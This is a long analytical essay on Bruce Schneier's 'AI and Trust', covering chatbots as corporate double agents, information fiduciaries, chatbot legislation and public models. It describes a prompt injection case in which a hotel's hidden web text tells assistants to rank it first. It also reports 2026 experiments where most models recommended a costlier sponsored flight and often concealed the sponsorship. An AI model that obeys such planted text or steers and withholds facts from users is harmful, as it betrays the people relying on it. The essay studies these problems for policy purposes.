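# Bruce Schneier's "AI and Trust": friendly AI, corporate power and regulation

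## Two kinds of trust and the 2023 warning about friendly AI

"AI and Trust" is an essay by Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on computer security who lectures on public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He first gave it as a talk at the school on 20 September 2023. The school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published it on 27 November, and Schneier posted it on his blog a week later. His premise is that trusting a friend and trusting a service are "fundamentally different", as he put it in an abstract for a talk at the Santa Fe Institute. He argues that people will mistake chatbots and digital assistants for friends when they are services run by companies, and that the companies will use the mistake against them. He concludes that governments should regulate the companies.

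### Morals, reputation, laws and security

Schneier's account of trust goes back to his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, in which he examines why societies hold together when people can often gain by cheating. He told readers of *Inkwell*, The WELL's online forum for conversations with authors, that his central metaphor was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this puzzle from game theory, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In a society, the defectors are people who put their own interest above the group's, and too many of them ruin things for everyone.

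Four mechanisms limit how many people cheat. Morals restrain people from within, and reputation restrains them through what others will think of them. Laws penalize cheating, and security technologies such as door locks make it harder. Schneier called all four "societal pressure" and remarked that "it's all coercion, really". According to a 2012 review in Forbes, *Why Doesn't Society Just Fall Apart?*, morals work best in small groups, reputation in small and medium-sized ones, and laws and institutional rules in large ones.

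The trust in that book was already impersonal. In an interview with Shepherd, a book site, Schneier described it as closer to predictability than to intimacy, and gave airline pilots, hotel clerks and cash machines as examples. In 2023 he changed how he grouped the four mechanisms, saying he had not appreciated how different morals and reputation are from laws and security technologies. Morals and reputation operate between people with some human connection, and they support what he now calls interpersonal trust, which is trust in a particular person's character and intentions. Laws and security technologies support social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably, whatever their motives. He now describes only laws and technologies as forcing people to behave well.

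Schneier's own examples don't fit this sorting neatly. One of his main illustrations of social trust is an Uber ride. Driver and passenger are strangers, yet neither expects the other to cheat or attack, because the company tracks them both and each gives the other a star rating, which is a form of reputation. Schneier also says that corporations are exactly as immoral as "the law and their reputations" let them be, so reputation constrains organisations too. (Schneier's 2025 *AI and Trust*, a rewrite for the magazine Communications of the ACM, drops the reference to law and reputation and describes corporations as simply as immoral "as they can get away with".) It seems more accurate to say that reputation supports both kinds of trust, and that software can now spread it among strangers as gossip does among neighbours.

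Schneier illustrates the difference between the two kinds of trust with the example of sending a parcel across town. Someone who asks a friend to take it relies on what she knows of that person, which limits her to people she knows. If she pays the Post Office instead, the clerk, the sorter and the driver can all be strangers, because laws and technologies keep the service predictable. Only the paid service can grow into something like FedEx. Schneier makes the same point about restaurants. Diners trust the health codes rather than the cooks, and a fast-food kitchen full of teenagers is probably safer than an expensive restaurant's kitchen, because the company's procedures govern everything the staff do.

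A system that must serve everyone has to run on rules, and Schneier concedes that bias and prejudice come in with them. It also has to ignore most of the context, so it lacks the flexibility of a friend who knows the circumstances. He cites bank loans as a gain, because borrowers once needed a personal relationship with a banker, while now an algorithm decides and they have more lenders to choose from. A reader signing as Matthias U fairly objected in a comment on the blog version of *AI and Trust* that the extra choice doesn't help an applicant whom the algorithm rejects and who no longer has a person to appeal to. Schneier left the passage on bias and context out of both the 2025 rewrite and the short *AI and Trust* (2024), which appeared in English and Korean, so social trust appears to have fewer drawbacks in those versions than in the original.

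### Friends, services and double agents

Schneier thinks that using one word for both kinds of trust leads people into a category error, in which they treat one kind of thing as another. They already do this with corporations. English uses the same grammar for companies and people, the law gives companies some of the rights of persons, and marketing departments give them mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier catches himself doing it in the talk, just after saying that corporations "like" the confusion. He thinks a company can't be a friend, so a customer who feels that she has a personal relationship with a brand is giving a service the trust that suits a friend.

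People already use search engines, social networks and online shops as though these were agents acting for them. Google puts paid links at the top of its results, Facebook and Instagram fill their feeds with sponsored posts, and Amazon sells places in its product searches. Data brokers buy records of what people do online, assemble them into dossiers and sell these to companies that use them to influence the same people. Schneier calls such services double agents because they appear to work for the user while also secretly working for their owner. The trade in dossiers is better evidence for his term than sponsored posts, which usually carry a label, because it is far harder for users to see.

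Schneier expects AI to make matters worse, and first gives two reasons. One is that AI systems are relational. People talk with them in ordinary language, and they readily ascribe human qualities to anything that talks back. When a chatbot recommends an airline, the traveller cannot tell whether the fare is the best one for her or the airline paid for the mention, and the conversational manner helps to hide the difference. Similarly, a political party might have paid to slant the answer to a question about politics. The other reason is intimacy. A personal assistant is more useful the more it knows, so its owner will want it running all day and learning from everything she does. Schneier imagines it as a therapist, life coach and relationship counsellor. Everything that lets it anticipate her needs would also help a company manipulate her.

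Both reasons rest on Schneier's claim that people tend to assume a thing is the same on the inside as on the outside, or in his terms, that its implementation matches its interface. The assumption holds for other people. It does little harm with a government office, which looks like a bureaucracy and is one. With a company, it can lead a customer to mistake the spokesperson for the organisation. A chatbot is the extreme case because it talks like a person throughout but is only a system that a company has built and trained. Schneier thinks the gap between interface and implementation is wider here than in anything people have met before. Users do not see how the company trained the model, what biases it has, or what instructions the company has given it.

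A company could build an assistant that was less personal and more obviously a service, as a search engine is. Schneier infers that companies want users to mistake the assistant for a friend, but he offers no evidence about their motives, and there are other explanations. Manzini, Keeling, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, accept that developers may add human-like features to make a product appealing. But they also observe that some of these features are accidental, and that seeing a person in a machine is largely involuntary. A user could therefore come to depend on an assistant emotionally without anyone having planned it. Schneier's prediction could still hold, since a company can profit from a confusion it never meant to cause. But because the tendency to see a person in a machine is largely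 involuntary, a plainer interface may only partly prevent that confusion.

Schneier brings up power late in the 2023 talk. Residents of a town have to rely on the local police, whatever they think of them, because there is no other force to call, and some companies have a similar hold on their customers. Schneier prefers to say that people "entrust" themselves in such cases, and he expects them to have no choice but to do so with AI. The AI's friendly manner then hides the imbalance of power, because users focus on the person it seems to be and forget the company behind it. In the 2025 version, power has become one of three numbered reasons for concern, alongside the relational and the intimate. Its greater prominence makes sense, because someone who sees through the friendliness may still have no other assistant to turn to, and that dependence can hurt her even if she isn't confused.

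Schneier calls this harm hidden exploitation, and he lists five other ways in which trust in AI can fail. They are fraud, where the AI is trying to steal from the user; mistaken expertise, where the user takes a confident tone for knowledge; incompetency, where the AI cannot do what the user believed it could; inconsistency, where it fails to repeat an earlier behaviour; and illegality, where it fails to obey the law as the user assumed it would. Confusing friends with services explains only some of these failures. A user who correctly saw her chatbot as a service would still suffer from mistaken expertise, incompetency and inconsistency, because these are failures of reliability, and people expect a service to be reliable.

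### Trust and mere reliance

The older philosophical distinction between trust and reliance casts doubt on the premise that there are two kinds of trust. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will, which leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them.

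Most philosophers now agree that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is, as Carolyn McLeod reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. McLeod adds that beyond a certain threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. This is awkward for Schneier, who describes social trust as "no more than reliability and predictability" and whose Uber passenger feels safe because the company is watching. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, and he might disappoint them, but he is not trustworthy. Schneier's well-regulated corporation closely resembles this employer. Even the first example in his talk, the phone that woke him on time, is like the alarm clock McLeod uses as an example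 of something that can't betray anyone. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, similarly complained that most of what Schneier calls trust is the absence of any perceived risk.

Several writers have applied the distinction to AI. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Baier and on Karen Jones, who holds that trusting people includes expecting them to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Ryan holds that nothing can move an AI system in this way, so people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it. Ryan also holds that calling it trustworthy takes responsibility away from those who build and use it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see machines as human. By this standard, Schneier's call for "trustworthy AI" encourages the mistake he warns against in the same talk, which is taking machines for friends.

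Philosophers still disagree on this point. McLeod's entry also records the objection that people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them. *Contextual Trust* (2023) goes further and argues that even objects can be trusted companions in a person's projects. It builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that the failure of a deeply integrated object can feel more like losing a limb than losing a gadget. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) counts "procedural trust", which relies on rules and formal controls and is very close to Schneier's social trust, as one type of trust.

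But if the strict view is right and social trust is only reliance, most of the argument survives and its central charge becomes stronger. The user is then expecting good will where there is none, rather than confusing two kinds of trust. The explanation of her mistake still works, because people use "trust" for both attitudes in everyday speech. The case for regulation requires only that laws make services dependable. Whether people treat AI systems as social agents is also a separate question from whether they are right to, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say that they trust an AI, but not that they trust the moon.

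This makes talk of betrayal harder to justify. If a chatbot quietly favours a paying airline, the chatbot has betrayed nobody, so only the company could have. Ryan's account allows for this, because people who use eBay rely on the website and its algorithms but can trust the company to honour its commitments to them. Duenser and Douglas similarly describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Schneier seems to rule this out when he says that corporations are not moral. His division into friends and services has no obvious place for a stranger, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes someone a duty and wrongs her by neglecting it. Yet his own proposal for data fiduciaries, organisations with a legal duty to use a person's data in her interest, depends on that kind of relationship.

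Contented customers would not count for much as evidence against Schneier's charge, because a company that wants to keep its users has every reason to serve them well wherever they can check, but could still exploit them where they can't. Russell Hardin considers a person trustworthy if he wants to keep a relationship going and therefore makes the other party's interests part of his own, so such a company would appear to qualify. McLeod's entry gives a counterexample to this theory, in which an employer treats the women who work for him well because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. Like a company that hides its exploitation, he can look after the interests they know to be at stake and ignore the one they don't know about.

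### Competence, alignment and the driverless car

Manzini and colleagues consider the objection that trust in AI is a category error, but they keep the word in a broad sense, partly because some users experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know they are dealing with a machine. They divide trust differently from Schneier, into competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it should, and alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. In one of their examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, although it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Schneier has a similar airline example, but Manzini and colleagues attribute the problem to misplaced alignment trust in the developer.

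The distinction between competence trust and alignment trust matches poorly with Schneier's distinction between social and interpersonal trust. A service might be dependably on its user's side because the law requires it, which would make it aligned without making it a friend. Alignment trust can also rest on professional duty rather than affection. Someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to care for her health because doctors have a duty to do so. In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier treats belief in another's good will and belief in his competence as parts of the same attitude, whereas Schneier sorts whole relationships into one kind or the other. Here the division into competence and alignment is more useful because it separates the failures on Schneier's list into those of competence (mistaken expertise and incompetency) and those of alignment (fraud and hidden exploitation).

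The two accounts also disagree about friendliness. Schneier treats an AI's human manner as a trap, while Manzini and colleagues think it can sometimes help. For example, a warm AI tutor may get a child to work harder at calculus without giving the child any false belief about what the tutor is. They also note that people form bonds with AI systems even when fully aware that the systems are machines. If so, "category error" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because it suggests a mistake that information would correct. An attachment that persists despite that information needs some other remedy.

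Within two weeks of Schneier's blog post, Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, applied the distinction to his own field in *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023). Koopman argued that car companies ask the public to trust a "computer driver" as if it were a person of superhuman skill. A human driver may have a conscience, and risks prison and points on a licence. None of that applies to software, so public confidence has to rest on the rules that bind the manufacturer. Koopman judged those rules so weak that they barely existed, and blamed the industry's lobbying and messaging. His main example was Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, whose driverless permits California had suspended that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

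A robotaxi can carry passengers without chatting or acting as anyone's therapist. If Koopman is right that the public has still learned to think of it as a kind of person, then people can make this mistake without a conversational interface, and a company's publicity may be enough to cause it. Koopman also draws the line between the two kinds of trust differently from Schneier. He considers confidence that another motorist will try not to hit him interpersonal trust, while Schneier counts the thousands of drivers on the way to the airport among the strangers whom law and technology keep in check. Both are probably partly right. Baier had already noticed that trust often comes mixed with other sorts of reliance. A customer can count on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, and also trust him not to want her harmed.

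## Data fiduciaries, transparency laws and public models, 2023 to 2025

In the last part of the 2023 talk, Schneier turns to what governments should do. He starts from the claim that the market won't supply trustworthy AI on its own. He argues briefly that companies maximise profit at society's expense, and that watching and influencing people is too profitable for them to resist. He doesn't consider the obvious reply that a company could make money from honesty by charging a subscription, refusing all commissions and advertising the fact.

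*Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), an essay by Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, gives a better explanation of why this might fail. Balkin doubts that people get a fair deal when they hand over data for a free service. The company knows a great deal about them, but they can't see what it does. They can't judge what their data is worth either, because facts that look harmless individually can reveal a lot in combination. The data also exposes other people who never agreed to the deal. Of these problems, the imbalance of knowledge matters most for hidden exploitation. A traveller who can't tell an honest hotel recommendation from a paid one can't reward the honest company, which gives up commissions without gaining customers. A subscription wouldn't settle the matter, because a service without targeted ads can still collect and sell data, as Balkin points out in *How to Regulate and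 Not Regulate Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020).

Schneier wants government to regulate AI as it does food and flying, where safety codes spare people from checking for themselves. In a podcast for the Harvard Kennedy School (2023), he also asked for a new federal agency, because legislatures can't keep pace with the technology. But in the United States, he said, "the money gets what the money wants", and he blamed lobbying for the lack of privacy laws. Every remedy he proposes would face the same lobbying. In the 2025 rewrite, Schneier concedes that governments already struggle to regulate corporations, and says only that they must do it anyway.

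### Data fiduciaries and the hotel commission

A fiduciary is someone legally required to act in another person's interest. Schneier gives the examples of doctors, lawyers and accountants, whom the law holds to a higher standard because they need access to people's secrets to do their work. He wants the same for personal data, and says the idea isn't new but matters more once people have AI assistants. Balkin (2015) says he introduced the term "information fiduciary" in an essay the year before, and he developed the detailed theory in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

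Information fiduciaries would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care means securing the users' data and taking reasonable precautions against harm. Confidentiality means passing the data only to those who accept the same duties. Loyalty means not profiting at the users' expense and avoiding arrangements that would tempt the company to do so. Balkin thinks Facebook broke all three duties in the Cambridge Analytica affair. A researcher working for a political consultancy ran a personality quiz that about 300,000 people took, which gave him data on an estimated 87 million of their Facebook friends. Facebook had failed to vet him (care), had handed over the data without making sure he would protect it (confidentiality), and had let others manipulate its users for profit (loyalty).

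The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to an AI assistant that earns commission on hotel bookings. Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet room under $200. Hotel A suits her best, costs $150 and pays the assistant's operator nothing. Hotel B is noisier, costs $180 and pays the operator 10 per cent, or $18. If the operator has set the assistant to prefer B, the operator gains $18 and the traveller pays $30 more for a noisier room. That breaches the duty on any reading. Disclosing the commission in the terms of service would not excuse it, because Balkin's duties don't depend on what users have agreed to there.

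Now suppose hotel A pays the commission. The assistant recommends A and the traveller loses nothing. Balkin would probably allow this, since he accepts that a free service may show targeted ads without breaching its duties. But he also says such ads create "a perpetual conflict of interest", which the law should try to reduce. The operator could, for example, rank the hotels before looking up which ones pay. It could also charge every hotel the same flat fee, since a percentage commission rewards the operator for recommending expensive rooms.

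The hard case is when two hotels suit the user equally well but only one pays a commission. Choosing that one doesn't harm her, so a ban on profiting at her expense seems to permit it. The traditional law of agency is stricter, and generally stops an agent from keeping a secret commission even if the client lost nothing. Balkin wants digital companies to have lighter duties than doctors or lawyers because consumers expect less of them: "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer." But Schneier describes an assistant that knows its user's moods and acts as her therapist and butler, so the stricter rule seems to fit it better.

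### Khan and Pozen's objection

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School argued against the whole idea, warning that it would encourage complacency about the power of the large platforms. In their *Symposium* post summarising the article, they point out that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. The interests of Facebook's users often conflict with those of its shareholders, so a second set of duties would divide the directors' loyalties. Khan and Pozen doubt that anyone could resolve this conflict in the users' favour without dismantling the advertising business, which Balkin had ruled out.

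Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders but would still transform how these companies make money. Andrew Tuch, a specialist in corporate law, gives the legal reasoning in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would bind these companies like any other law. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that Delaware law already contains such a duty.

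Balkin and Tuch have the stronger argument about shareholders. Restaurant chains have shareholders, and health codes cost them money, but nobody thinks their directors therefore have divided loyalties. The objection about advertising is harder to answer. In 2018 Balkin opposed a ban on targeted ads, and in 2020 he wrote that even modest duties would force business models to change. These positions are consistent only if the duties would forbid something that now earns a lot of money. Balkin's clearest examples are manipulating users, addicting them and sharing their data carelessly. He leaves unclear whether the duties would also forbid a paid recommendation that is only slightly worse than the best one, and the answer may affect a great deal of advertising.

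Khan and Pozen were writing about Facebook, and some of their objections apply less well to chatbots. They argued that Facebook, unlike a doctor, gives no individual advice and doesn't need people's personal data to connect them with each other. A chatbot does give individual advice, and gives better advice the more it knows about the user. Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook has little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. This objection is weaker for chatbots that many people pay for directly, but it applies fully to free chatbots that carry advertising.

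### The North Carolina bills

Legislators have begun to apply the idea to chatbots, mainly in North Carolina. Senator Burgin filed Senate Bill 624 on 25 March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee a year later. Burgin then introduced a successor, Senate Bill 963, which went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May 2026. That year Senator Batch drafted an amendment to House Bill 301 (2026) that would also have created a duty of loyalty for chatbots.

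Few chatbot bills include such duties. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, along with three federal proposals. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker with more than eighty entries, lists only Senate Bill 624 under "Duty of Loyalty". The bill had not passed when Public Citizen last updated the tracker, on 20 May 2026.

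North Carolina's Senate Bill 963 would forbid companies to process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests (North Carolina General Assembly, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy*, 2026). The wording is close to that of the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who define loyalty in a summary for the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2020) as a prohibition on design and data processing that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust a company. The bill adds the word "significantly", so an operator could argue that a $30 difference in the price of a room doesn't qualify. But a separate clause forbids influencing users towards results against their best interests, however small the harm, and another requires loyalty when a chatbot personalises what it shows. Together these clauses would probably cover the assistant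 that prefers hotel B.

The bill would also require companies to detect and prevent emotional dependence on companion chatbots. This addresses Schneier's worry about artificial friends and goes beyond his fiduciary passage. ITIF, a technology think tank, objects to the whole approach. Its *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) lists the earlier bill's duty of loyalty among "sweeping and restrictive measures". ITIF prefers clear disclosures, limits on features that reward users for staying online, and testing by licensed professionals.

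*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American advocacy groups, proposes a simpler rule. It would forbid companies to use a person's chats to decide whether to show her an ad, which ad to show, or how to present it. A regulator could enforce this without first deciding what was in the traveller's best interests. But the rule might also forbid a paid recommendation of the hotel that really is best for her. It would also miss some disloyalty, because the model law counts something as an advertisement only if another business gives the chatbot company something in return. A company could therefore steer her towards its own hotels without breaking the ban, though it would still breach a duty of loyalty.

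A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce when companies can violate it in secret. According to The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, critics of Richards and Hartzog have argued that nobody would detect violations. The two reply that the duty would still limit what companies may do with data, whatever their privacy policies allow. That is true, but a limit that nobody can check works mainly on companies already inclined to obey it. Balkin's 2020 proposal deals with the problem more directly by requiring companies to let regulators inspect their algorithms.

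### What companies have to disclose

Schneier wants laws that make companies disclose when they use AI, how they train it, and what biases and tendencies it has. Current law requires some disclosure of AI use and training, but very little of biases and tendencies.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also contains rules on marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the American states that have passed or amended similar laws for chatbots. Such notices don't help people who are attached to a chatbot and already know it is an AI.

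Article 53 of the AI Act deals with training and has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained the model on, following a template from the European Commission. They must also keep technical documentation, including their methods for detecting bias in the data, and give it to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

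California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is more specific about training data. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of that data on their websites, including where it came from, whether they bought or licensed it, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block it, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

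Under these rules, the traveller would learn that she was talking to an AI and, if she looked, roughly what its developer had trained it on, but not that hotel B pays. The preference for B needn't come from the training data, because the operator can put it in the system prompt, instructions to the model that users normally don't see. Neither the two Articles nor AB 2013 requires companies to publish these prompts. Ordinary advertising law may require the operator to reveal the payment, but someone has to discover the payment before the law can be enforced. The disclosure laws therefore help journalists, copyright owners and regulators more than they help the person Schneier set out to protect.

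### Public models and Apertus

Schneier defines a public model as "a model built by the public for the public". Government, universities or non-profit groups would build it, individuals could run it, and anyone could develop products on top of it. It would be accountable politically as well as to the market, which for him means openness and responsiveness to public demands. He excludes three kinds of model that people also call public: a company's model that anyone may use, one that the government has licensed, and an open-source model that anyone may examine and modify. Meta's Llama models show why the last kind falls short, since anyone can download and alter them but Meta alone decides how to train the next one.

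In the podcast he called this an "AI public option" and compared it to medical research, which governments fund because companies neglect unprofitable work. He wants public models to exist alongside corporate ones. They would give people an alternative, which addresses his worry that users will have no choice but to entrust themselves to a few companies.

Switzerland has come close to building a public model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smaller version can run on a good personal computer. The three institutions published the parameters, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use. They did not train the model on material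 from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

Apertus meets Schneier's definition of a public model on origin, openness and access, but its political accountability is more doubtful. Both universities ultimately answer to the federal government, but neither parliament nor the voters decided how the model should behave. Its developers used their own expert judgement on the public's behalf when they wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide its answers on contested questions. A public model can also still become a double agent, because the licence lets any company put Apertus behind its own chat window with a system prompt that favours hotel B.

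Cost is the most familiar objection to public models. Balkin thought in 2018 that it might rule out government-run search engines and social networks. Even with a public supercomputer they had already built for science, the Swiss didn't match the leading companies. On the developers' own tests of general language ability, the larger Apertus scored about the same as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. That may be good enough for summarising a letter or answering questions about a form. But a public model limits corporate power only as far as people are willing to switch to it, and for demanding work most of them will want the most capable assistant.

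Balkin's larger fear was political control. In 2018 he warned that a government running such services would collect the personal data that Google and Facebook collect now, and in 2020 he added the risk of propaganda and government's poor record of innovation to his objections. Surveillance is less of a concern when people run a model on their own computers, because nobody else sees what they type, but the concern applies fully if the government hosts the chatbot. Senate Bill 963 in North Carolina would exempt government chatbots that serve official purposes from the duty of loyalty. Propaganda is the more serious problem, since whoever trains a model can slant its answers wherever it runs. Balkin doesn't object to state universities or public broadcasters, which governments fund but don't usually direct, and Apertus comes from institutions of that kind. Schneier wants both independence and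 responsiveness to public demands, but these institutions' independence also makes them less responsive.

### The 2025 rewrite and the argument from integrity

Schneier gave a new version of the talk on 29 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a large computer-security meeting in San Francisco, and *Communications of the ACM* published the text in June. He left out the passage on fiduciaries and gave no reason. In the new version, he called for laws on how AI services behave as double agents, including how much they may spy on users and when they may manipulate them. He also called for minimum security standards for the computers that run AI and for any AI that interacts with the outside world.

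Limits on double agents would provide some of the same protection as a duty of loyalty. But legislators have to decide in advance what to forbid, while a duty of loyalty also covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The advantage of specific limits is that companies know what the law requires of them.

Schneier still proposes public models. He now also accuses the AI industry of stretching the term "open source" to cover models with secret training data, but adds that some public models will need private data, such as a medical model trained on everyone's health records. The public could never inspect those records, so it would have to trust the builders in a way that users of Apertus don't.

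The longest addition by far is about integrity, which in computer security means that data and computation are correct and that nobody has improperly altered them. Security specialists usually group it with confidentiality, which keeps data secret, and availability, which keeps systems running. Schneier predicts that integrity will be the key security problem of the next decade. He argues that almost every AI system will have someone with an interest in its output, and that attackers will first try to change that output. If that fails, they will try to eavesdrop on the system or shut it down.

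One of the attacks he mentions is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI will read. Suppose hotel B pays no commission but puts a line on its web page, hidden from human visitors, that instructs AI assistants to rank it first. When the assistant reads the page to compare hotels, the model receives the hotel's words and the traveller's request as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish information from commands, so it may follow the hidden instruction and recommend B. The traveller would then end up in the noisier, more expensive room, even though nobody had stolen her data, the assistant had kept running, and its operator had earned nothing from the recommendation.

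A duty of loyalty alone would not have protected her, because the operator wasn't disloyal. Care is the only one of Balkin's three duties that would apply, and only if the operator could reasonably have prevented the attack. Schneier's new emphasis therefore fills a gap in the 2023 version, where nearly all the danger came from the company that owned the AI.

However, he defines integrity so broadly that his prediction is hard to test. His definition covers the quality and completeness of data as well as tampering, and honest mistakes as well as attacks. Failing to guarantee integrity counts as a breach even if nobody has altered anything. Invented facts and unrepresentative training data are therefore integrity failures too, so it would be surprising if integrity were not the main problem. The narrower claim that attackers will try to control what AI systems produce is more informative,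 and the hotel case supports it well.

Schneier also describes a product he is helping to build, the Active Wallet. It uses Solid, a standard for storing personal data, to keep a person's emails, payments and fitness records in one place under her control. Apps need her permission to read or change them, and an AI assistant would use them to act for her. In September 2023 Schneier was chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company that develops Solid, so he has a professional interest in the idea. The wallet would reduce her dependence on companies that hoard data. But a successful prompt injection can do far more damage through an assistant with access to all her data than through one that only books hotels. Schneier acknowledges that the wallet requires "an extraordinary amount of trust" and says that his team is building in protections from the start.

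For him, the underlying research problem is whether engineers can build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it, and he thinks the answer "isn't obviously yes, but it isn't obviously no, either". That uncertainty affects the security standards he wants, because governments can already order a company to reveal its commissions but can't usefully order it to install a defence that nobody has invented. Until someone invents a defence against prompt injection, standards may only be able to limit what an assistant can read and what it can do without asking.

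## Advertising and emotional pressure in chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Schneier predicted that people would treat chatbots as friends and that the companies behind them would take advantage of it. Either could happen without the other, since people can grow fond of a chatbot whose company treats them fairly, and a company can slant a chatbot's answers even if its users feel no attachment to it.

### Attachment

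In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot, and they socialised less. But the participants largely decided how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

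In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, Jason Phang and colleagues found that emotional conversations were rare and came disproportionately from a small group of heavy users. Schneier's 2023 prediction, "You will default to thinking of it as a friend," looks too strong for most users of a general-purpose assistant, though it may describe a minority well. But his argument doesn't depend on strong feelings, because a traveller can be exploited if she merely assumes that the chatbot is on her side, as a friend who knew about flights would be.

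### The airline question

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on Schneier's question about paid airline recommendations. A customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model, acting as a booking site's assistant, sees two flights. One costs $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsors the site, costs $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt contains a mild request to favour sponsors but lets the model decide what to recommend. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

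Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70 per cent, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

One polite sentence in a system prompt was enough to turn most of these assistants into double agents, at a cost to the customer of at least $500. A model that recommends the sponsor is doing roughly what the booking site asked, so these rates aren't evidence that models cheat customers of their own accord. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

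In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored one anyway. They said nothing false about either flight, but on average 65 per cent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95 per cent of the time. The system prompt did not tell the models either to hide or to disclose the sponsorship, so a company could end up with hidden advertising without asking for it.

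The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers with prestigious jobs (64 per cent) than to those in poorer circumstances (49 per cent). Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Just Ask for a Table*, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Its recommendation depended on whether the customer could afford the fare, and hardly at all on what the site would earn. Raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by at least 78.

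Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiment on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found an average rate of 46.9 per cent when they used GPT-4o to classify the replies. The rate was 71 per cent when a different model classified the same replies, so the exact percentages in this kind of research deserve some caution.

They then added a short request to the customer's message. Asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, cut the rate from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. The table may have contributed little, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4 per cent. Asking the model to drop its role and act as "my independent travel advisor" worked worst, leaving the rate at 20.1 per cent, so customers evidently do better to tell the model which flights to show than to ask it to change roles.

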